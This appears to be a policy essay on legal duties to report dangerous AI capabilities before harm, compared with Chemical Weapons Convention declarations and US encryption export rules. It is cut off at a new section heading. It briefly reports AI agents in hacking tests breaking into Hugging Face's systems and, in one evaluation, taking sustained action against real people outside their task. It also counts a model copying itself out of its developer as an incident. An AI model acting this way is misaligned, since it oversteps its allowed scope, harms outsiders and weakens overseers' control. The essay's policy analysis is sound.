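# Duties to Notify Governments of Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Harm Occurs

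## What it means to report a capability before harm

Some laws require AI developers to tell a government what a model can do, or will probably be able to do, before any harm occurs. Governments have long placed similar duties on companies that handle certain chemicals, exporters of encryption software and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. The United States applied the idea to AI in a 2023 executive order, and other governments have since written their own versions.

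Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can discover unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The developer could report this to a government immediately, or it could wait until somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's computers and then report the break-in. A rule that requires the early report has a *capability trigger*, meaning that the duty arises from what the model can do, or what the rule presumes it can do, whether or not harm has occurred. If a rule requires only the later report, it has an *incident trigger*, and the duty arises because something has already gone wrong.

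OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both a dangerous capability and an incident. The company announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. It also discussed an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under a rule that required companies to report only incidents, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in but not Astra's capabilities.

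An incident need not injure anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat both the theft of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and a model copying itself out of the company as serious incidents. The dividing line between a dangerous capability and an incident is therefore whether something has happened.

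### Notification, publication and licensing

*Notification* means telling a government something without needing its permission to continue. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify the European Commission when they develop a model with "systemic risk", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act uses this term for large-scale risk arising from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Companies can keep working after they notify the Commission. *Licensing*, by contrast, prohibits an activity until a government permits it. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a government that receives a notice may have other powers. The Commission, for example, can demand safety measures or the recall of a model from the market.

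*Publication* means telling everyone. On August 7, 2026, more than three weeks before it reached a conclusion about Astra's abilities, OpenAI said in a public statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the highest level on the company's own scale of cyber danger. OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with safety and security researchers. But a public warning reaches attackers on the same day as defenders, so *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, would have developers report privately first. This follows a practice in computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and gives it time to fix the flaw before announcing anything. OpenAI's statement was probably too general to help attackers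 much, but a technical account of the flaws Astra had found would have helped them more.

### Four kinds of capability trigger

The bluntest trigger for reporting is a physical or computational quantity. For AI this has nearly always meant training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The developer has to track it, and the regulator has to define what counts and adjust the threshold as the technology changes, but neither needs to know what the model can do.

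A government can instead publish a list of items or activities, such as particular chemicals or kinds of experiment. Checking one's own work against a list is fairly easy. The regulator has the harder job of writing and revising the list, because anything left off it goes unreported. Lists also work best for things that can be defined precisely, as a chemical can by its formula. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests "advanced cyber offensive capabilities" as one entry for an AI list, but that entry has no such definition, and somebody has to test a model to find out whether it applies.

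That leads to triggers based on test results. The developer must run the test and make an honest effort to get the model's best performance. The regulator must choose the test, the conditions and the score that triggers a report, which has proved difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities but concedes that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), as of July 2025 only one AI company, xAI, had named in its safety framework the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not decided which scores would lead to which response. The same paper, which is about a government-led AI project, recommends setting the score for reporting below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The advice seems sound for private developers too, because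 a report sent at the moment the risk becomes unacceptable leaves no time to act on it.

Finally, a rule can rest on the developer's own judgement of risk. On OpenAI's scale, for example, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. No single score can establish either ability. OpenAI relied on benchmarks and expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, and concluded that the model was Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, also found a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two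 findings may well be compatible, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But a legal duty that depended on the word would leave the developer considerable discretion.

A regulator who relies on the developer's judgement therefore needs staff who can question it and a definition precise enough to check it against. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies afraid of liability may report everything and overwhelm the officials who read the reports, while companies unsure whether the law protects them for reporting may hold back.

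### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from following one parameter through its work on one token. As the model processes the token, the parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameter, and this costs about twice as much, so another 4. "Active" matters because some models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. The Commission's guidelines state the formula with total parameters, but they state it for dense models, where every parameter handles every token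 and the two numbers coincide.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model crosses the 10^26 threshold under any rule that counts later training.

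In the EU, later training does count. The European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It leaves out the compute used for safety testing and the compute used to train a large model from which a smaller one then learned. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. For an estimate of 9 × 10^25, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. If a regulator allowed the same margin at the 10^26 threshold, the example model could fall on either side even before any reinforcement learning.

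A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, and its assumption that chips achieve 50% of their peak speed, 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 50 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for twelve weeks. A developer can do this calculation before the run starts, which is earlier than any test of the finished model.

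However, compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Models like it improve when they get more computing time to think about a question, and a count of training compute leaves that time out. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have rules apply to companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argue, however, that for any fixed amount of thinking time the model with more training compute still tends to do better, and that most developers can easily tell whether a model crosses a compute threshold. They recommend compute as a first filter, complemented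 by capability tests. This is a persuasive defence of the filter, but it gives little support to a rule that uses compute alone, because knowing that a model took 10^26 FLOP to train tells a government nothing specific about what the model could do to hospitals or with pathogens.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can materially help cause serious harm. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, published a clear example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model from the US company Anthropic.

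The institute first tested Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each exercise tests only one skill, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, and directed it to attack. It took over the whole network in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

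Three successes in ten attempts is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65%. A duty to report any model that *ever* completes the simulation would have covered Mythos Preview, but one limited to models that *usually* complete it would not. The model was still improving when it hit the token limit and would probably have got further with a larger budget. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

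Tests of this sort become outdated quickly. The institute's internal estimate in February 2026, given in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. By December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder simulation, in every completed run. This simulation has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It adds that there was again no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models'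 cyber safeguards, which is reasonable for testing what a model can do, but means the result does not show what a member of the public could get from it.

The testing can go wrong. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work after restricting the agents' internet access and adding live monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

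### The case for early notice, and the worry about it

Early notice matters mainly because it gives governments time to act. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen may spread faster than a government can respond, and some of the damage may be permanent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) observes that researchers working on frontier systems are often among the first to identify a new capability. Officials who hear early can use the model to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, or press DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives both examples and adds that the advantage lasts only while hostile actors are unaware of the capability or have no access to a model that has it.

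A dangerous capability may never lead to harm. For a hospital to be attacked, somebody has to want to attack it, get past the model's safeguards and then get past the hospital's defences. A government that reacts to the capability alone may obstruct useful work to prevent something that was never going to happen. The developer may also be overstating what it has built. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had done so, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had since issued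 fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with either a false alarm or a warning that worked, and the number of attacks is not enough to tell which it was.

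## Declaring chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to report on factories that could help produce them. A company that makes thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, may have to tell its government how much it made last year and how much it expects to make next year. The company may have to report even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing, because thiodiglycol is also a raw material for mustard gas.

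The *Chemical Weapons Convention* binds the 193 states that have joined it, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees it. Every member must send the OPCW yearly declarations about its chemical industry. Each member must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, and national laws require companies to give this office their figures. In practice, each company measures its own output and works out whether it has crossed a threshold, and the OPCW checks afterwards.

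### The quantities that trigger a declaration

The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, with stricter rules for riskier chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains less dangerous agents and important weapon ingredients, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been weapons or weapon ingredients but that industry uses in very large amounts.

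The quantities are in the treaty's Verification Annex.

| Chemical | Yearly quantity that triggers a declaration | Yearly quantity that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 1, for protection against chemical weapons | Any amount | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
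| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes at one site | 200 tonnes at one site |

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals go well beyond reporting. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists) allows a state to hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than 1 tonne of them in total. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine has nothing to declare. Above that, the government must approve the facility. The state must send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before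 a new facility starts work, and must agree inspection procedures with the organisation before it opens. Planned changes also require 180 days' notice. When one state transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, except for tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, sent for medical diagnosis. Transfers to countries outside the treaty are illegal. A company that wants to make sarin for testing gas masks therefore needs a licence from its own government, which must also notify the OPCW.

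The last two rows of the table concern chemicals on no schedule. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* calls the sites that make them "other chemical production facilities" and exempts those that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. UK government (2016) guidance for companies explains that these sites matter because they are versatile enough to make other things. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Many nerve agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already handles those elements would probably be easier to convert. This is the treaty's purest capability trigger, since it covers a plant because of what its equipment could make, even though its actual products may be harmless.

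### One plant, from output figure to inspection

Suppose a company plans to start making thiodiglycol in 2027, with 12 tonnes expected that year. The chemical is in part B of Schedule 2, so the plant exceeds the thresholds for declaration (1 tonne) and inspection (10 tonnes). The company gives its forecast to the national authority. The Schedule 2 rules, which FAS also reproduces, require the state to pass the forecast to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, so by early November 2026. If the company does not decide on the production until mid-2027, the state must declare it at least five days before production starts.

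The declaration names the plant and its owner and gives the plant's address, building number and production capacity, along with the expected quantity and the purpose. It also states whether the plant makes only this chemical or can switch between several, and which countries will receive direct exports. By the end of March 2028, the state must send a second declaration with the amount the plant actually made. The OPCW tracks who has filed. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers the declarations received by March 31, 2026.

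Inspectors must make their first visit within a year of the first declaration of production. They give the government at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They read the plant's records, follow the pipes from the raw materials to the reaction vessels and on to storage, and check how the plant handles its waste. They also take samples to check that nobody is making undeclared scheduled chemicals. Their main aims are to confirm that there is no Schedule 1 chemical on the site, that output matches the declaration and that none of the thiodiglycol has been diverted. After that, the plant can expect at most two further inspections a year, at unpredictable times. These can continue after a year of little or no production, because the rule covers production over three years.

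If the company had made only 6 tonnes, the state would have declared the plant, but the OPCW would not have inspected it routinely. The declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to Schedule 2 declarations. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants before they are large enough for routine inspection.

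If inspectors find a problem at a plant, the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can ask the government concerned to fix it by a set date. The Council can also take grave and urgent cases to the United Nations, but the OPCW cannot close the plant.

### Chemicals on no list

People could evade a list of banned chemicals by inventing new ones, so the treaty uses a *general purpose criterion*, which defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine or protection. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The schedules only determine what the OPCW monitors.

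The criterion extends the ban to unlisted chemicals but does not extend routine reporting to them. Chlorine is on no schedule because waterworks everywhere need it, yet a state that fills bombs with it has made chemical weapons. A state must declare any chlorine it holds for use as a weapon, but only a state willing to admit that it has chemical weapons would do so. The Novichok nerve agents were also illegal as weapons before they were listed. Attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but the Schedule 1 duties to declare facilities and announce transfers did not apply to Novichoks until they were added to the schedule in June 2020.

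### Trade secrets

Companies would resist these rules if their competitors could learn from the declarations. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may ask only for the minimum it needs, and its staff see confidential material only when their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident that is unrelated to the treaty. The host government can point out equipment or documents it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, and the most sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant.

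The reporting rules also limit the information that could leak. For a Schedule 3 chemical, a company reports its output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Other member states can ask for a list of the Schedule 2 plants, with their addresses, main activities and chemicals, but under the annex, that list does not include capacity, quantities or customers. In its annual report, the OPCW still refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that country's request. A company whose information does leak has little recourse against the OPCW. The Director-General can punish the employee responsible, but the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for what its staff disclose.

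### How it has worked

The treaty has been a success for weapons that states admitted to having. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all of the roughly 70,500 tonnes they had declared in the most dangerous class, and the OPCW had verified the destruction (OPCW, 2025).

The industrial inspections have also become routine. The OPCW carried out 200 in 2024: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at other chemical production facilities. This last group, which received more than two-thirds of the inspections, qualifies by making chemicals that are on no schedule. Its inspections took about 8 inspector-days each, compared with 21 for a Schedule 1 facility. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China that year. The system therefore reaches private companies in countries that distrust one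 another. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), Britain's representative, Rampling, supported restoring the number of inspections to 241 a year.

Inspections cover a smaller share of sites in countries with larger chemical industries. The annex caps a country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities, combined, at 3 plus 5% of the number it has declared, or at 20 if that is lower. A country with 40 such sites can receive 5 inspections a year, one for every eight sites. The limit of 20 is reached at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000, each site would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average. That may be enough to keep honest companies careful about their paperwork, but it seems unlikely to catch a determined cheat.

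Every state must make a separate declaration of the chemical weapons it already has within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria cheated on this declaration. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and an OPCW team began questioning its declaration in 2014. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors gave the inspectors access. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) said it had "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the size of their programme. Syria had declared 26 sites, but Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

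In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. In October the new government handed over about 100,000 documents, according to Jeles's report for the state news agency, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026). The OPCW said Assad's officials had tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead it, but that is only half true. Although its experts saw that the declaration was wrong, the weapons stayed hidden for more than a decade, and it took a change of government to find them.

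The treaty has a stronger tool for such cases, the *challenge inspection*, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory. The OPCW has to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours. No state is known to have ever requested one, even in Syria, so nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would admit inspectors at such short notice. Part of the reason may be that finding nothing would embarrass the state that requested the inspection, and the Council can consider making that state pay if the request was abusive. Governments also have gentler options, such as a formal question that the other state must answer within 10 days.

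### Substances and models

Much of this system, including the 1-tonne ceiling, works because people can weigh chemicals, and a kilogram of thiodiglycol is equally useful for mustard gas whoever owns it. Inspectors can compare the raw materials that entered a plant with the product and waste that left, and a large unexplained loss suggests that someone diverted material. AI models have no good equivalent. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, so checking the developer's stock would not reveal the theft. Thirty days' notice is practical for drums of chemicals on a ship, but a model can cross a border over the internet in hours. Training compute can be measured, but it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

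The general purpose criterion is also much less useful for AI models. With chemicals, quantity is evidence of intent, since medical research doesn't require 5 tonnes of sarin. A general-purpose model is equally suited to peaceful and harmful work, and there is no similar quantity that would reveal what someone intends to do with it. Any harmful intent usually belongs to a user the developer has never met.

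Other parts of the treaty do not depend on weighing chemicals and could be adapted to AI. A developer can forecast its next training run much as a factory forecasts next year's output. A government could set a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for inspection, and it could hold its inspectors to the OPCW's confidentiality rules. The closest parallel is probably the treaty's rules for other chemical production facilities. Like a large data centre, these sites can be put to many uses, and they must be reported because of what they could make, before anyone knows what they will make.

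Syria's case is weaker evidence against a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities than it first appears. The Syrian government lied to an international body that had no power to force entry. A national AI law would require companies to report to their own government, which has courts, search warrants and fines. Syria is a much better guide to what could go wrong if governments had to declare their own AI projects to one another.

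## Notifying the US government before exporting encryption

Kilograms are no use for measuring encryption software, so US export rules depend instead on how strong the encryption is.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects bank transfers, and it also keeps American spies from reading the messages of foreign armies. For decades the US government regulated it as a weapon. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still runs the controls. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* states that the government controls this software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", whatever ideas the code may express. This capability trigger applies even if none of a company's customers poses a threat.

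### The key-length threshold

The controls cover symmetric encryption, which locks and unlocks a message with the same key, if the key is longer than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who has no better method than trying every possible key. For RSA, a common method with separate keys for locking and unlocking, the threshold is 512 bits. It is higher because an attacker can break RSA by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every possible key.

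These thresholds come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the group drew up its lists in 1996 and has revised them by consensus every year since. Each state then writes the changes into its own law.

Wassenaar's members set the threshold at 56 bits in December 1998. Five months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried all 7.2 × 10^16 possible 56-bit keys in roughly nine days. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken about 10^20 years. 56-bit encryption was therefore already breakable when the states set the threshold, and practically any product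 that offered serious protection was above it.

### License Exception ENC

A company needs a licence to export controlled encryption anywhere except Canada, but most products qualify for License Exception ENC, which replaces the licence with reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the conditions, which depend on the kind of product. The exception does not cover any exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

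| Product | Before the first export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most consumer products with standard encryption, such as a messaging app | Company classifies the product itself | No report |
| Mass-market chips; ordinary business products | Company classifies the product itself | Yearly report |
| Specialist encryption chips and code libraries; non-standard algorithms; forensic tools | 30-day classification request | Sales reports for forensic and some network-analysis tools |
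| Large network equipment; unpublished source code; tools for breaking into networks or breaking codes | 30-day classification request, plus a licence for some government customers | Sales reports twice a year |

The yearly report is a spreadsheet that lists each new product once. It covers the previous calendar year and is due by February 1, so almost thirteen months may pass before BIS hears about a product first exported on January 2. A company with nothing new to report must send an email confirming that nothing has changed.

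The 30-day route is more demanding. Suppose a company has designed a router that carries 300 megabits of encrypted traffic per second between distant offices, using 256-bit keys. The router counts as network infrastructure because its keys are longer than 80 bits and it carries more than 250 megabits per second. On March 1 the company files a classification request with a technical questionnaire about the product's encryption algorithms, key lengths and key management. If the company invented an algorithm, it must include a description and the source code for that algorithm. It can immediately sell the router to a carmaker in Germany, which is on a list of mostly allied countries. From March 31 it can also sell to a carmaker in Brazil, unless BIS has objected. It still needs a licence to sell to Brazil's army. By August 1 it must report who bought the routers in the first half of the year,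 with addresses and quantities.

Since BIS's silence counts as permission, the scheme falls between notification and licensing. BIS can stop the 30-day clock if it needs more information to classify the product. It can also demand further technical details at any time, even years later, and suspend the company's right to use the exception if the company doesn't answer within 14 days (or 28, with an extension). A company must file a new request if it changes a product's algorithms, but not for ordinary patches. It also doesn't need to file a request to send encryption to its own foreign subsidiaries and employees for internal use, including developing new products.

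Companies also send every request and report to an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). The coordinator's email address ends in nsa.gov. The NSA protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so few organisations are better able to check a company's description of its encryption. But the NSA may later want to break the same products, and the conditions for License Exception ENC do not limit what it may do with the information companies submit.

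### The email notice for published code

For years, people who published encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program) had a much lighter duty. They had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the coordinator a copy of the code or the web address where it could be found. Older BIS guidance required this notice by the time of export, which for code on the open internet meant the moment of posting. Once the author had sent the email, the code was no longer subject to the export rules, and the author did not have to wait for an answer.

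In March 2021 BIS stopped requiring the email for everything except "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means algorithms that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. It expected to receive 80% fewer notices. An author who still has to notify must send a new email if the code moves to a different web address, but not if the code changes at the same address, so an official who wants to follow the changes has to keep checking the page.

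The same amendments ended the yearly report for most mass-market products. BIS expected this to eliminate 60% of the reports, because about 75% covered only mass-market products and about 80% of the products in those reports used standard encryption. BIS said that the change would spare exporters work while still meeting national security goals, which suggests that it had little use for those reports.

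### Bernstein and Junger

The email notice had replaced a licence requirement, and two lawsuits probably helped bring about the change. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code is speech.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It treated the licence as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.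 The government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and a judge dismissed that case in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court in 1998, when the judge reasoned that code is mainly a device for getting things done. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although what a program can do still affects how far the government may regulate it. By then, new rules issued in January 2000 let people publish source code without a licence if they notified the government by email. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial judge to reconsider under those rules and did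 not rule on them itself.

Neither appeals court decided whether the government can require people to give notice about their code. A notice requirement compels a statement to the government rather than silencing the author, and American courts judge compelled statements under separate precedents. They have been fairly tolerant when a business has to disclose plain facts, and less so when it has to take a position on something contested. A web address is a plain fact, but a developer's opinion of whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon is much less so. Critics of state AI disclosure laws have also raised free-speech objections. A notice requirement with a compulsory wait before publication would also be hard to distinguish from a short licence.

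The two cases don't settle whether an AI model's parameters are speech, because both courts relied on programmers' ability to read source code. Nobody can read a trillion parameters that way.

### From encryption to AI models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US government extended export controls to model weights (a model's parameters). *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, calls these the first export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, by citing the danger that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or support powerful cyberattacks. BIS was also concerned about theft.

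The control covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that this count included later training as well as the initial run. The control applied only to closed weights, which the developer keeps private. Developers could still publish open-weight models, and foreign customers could still use closed ones over the internet.

This was licensing rather than notification. A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, although an exception covered companies from 18 friendly destinations, such as Japan and Germany. Officials would refuse licences by default for companies from anywhere else.

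The rule's threshold could also move. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a provision that exempts a closed model if its developer used less compute than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose matching the best published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be exempt, even though it is above the original threshold. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt. The exemption makes sense for export control, since there is little point in blocking the export of a model no better than what foreigners can download for free.

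Nobody found out how well this would work, because two days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the government would withdraw the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and harmful to relations with dozens of countries, and said that officials had orders not to enforce them.

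The formal repeal took longer. BIS sent a regulation to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In June 2026 the government placed controls on particular Anthropic models.

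### When technology overtakes a threshold

Wassenaar's members could have raised the 56-bit threshold in any year since 1998 but have not. Almost every product now uses keys of at least 128 bits, so the threshold does little more than separate products with meaningful encryption from those without it.

The United States adapted by adding exemptions. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2002) first let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review. It later let companies classify most such products themselves, and in 2021 it stopped asking for most of the reports. A company that now lengthens only the keys in a product BIS has already classified just has to send a short report before exporting the new version. The rules that still matter in practice concern the type of product, the customer and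 whether the algorithm is standard.

An outdated threshold does limited damage if officials keep adding exemptions, but they may be slow to do so. The US required email notices for ordinary published encryption code for 21 years, though the NSA probably gained little from messages pointing it to public websites.

A compute threshold for AI will probably age worse than a key-length threshold for encryption. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations, just as ordinary products passed 56 bits. But better training methods also let developers build more capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Encryption doesn't have this second problem, because no engineering can protect a 40-bit key from an attacker who tries every possibility.

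The diffusion rule's moving threshold addressed only the first problem, and it would be a poor template for a reporting duty. It lifted controls on a closed model once an equally capable one was free to download, which is when a government preparing for attacks would most want to know what such models can do.

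## Reporting biology experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous

Since 2014, US rules on pathogen research have required research institutions to tell the government about certain experiments based on effects that scientists can reasonably anticipate, whether or not those effects ever appear. Such forecasts are much less certain than the length of an encryption key, which anyone can check.

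### The ferret experiments

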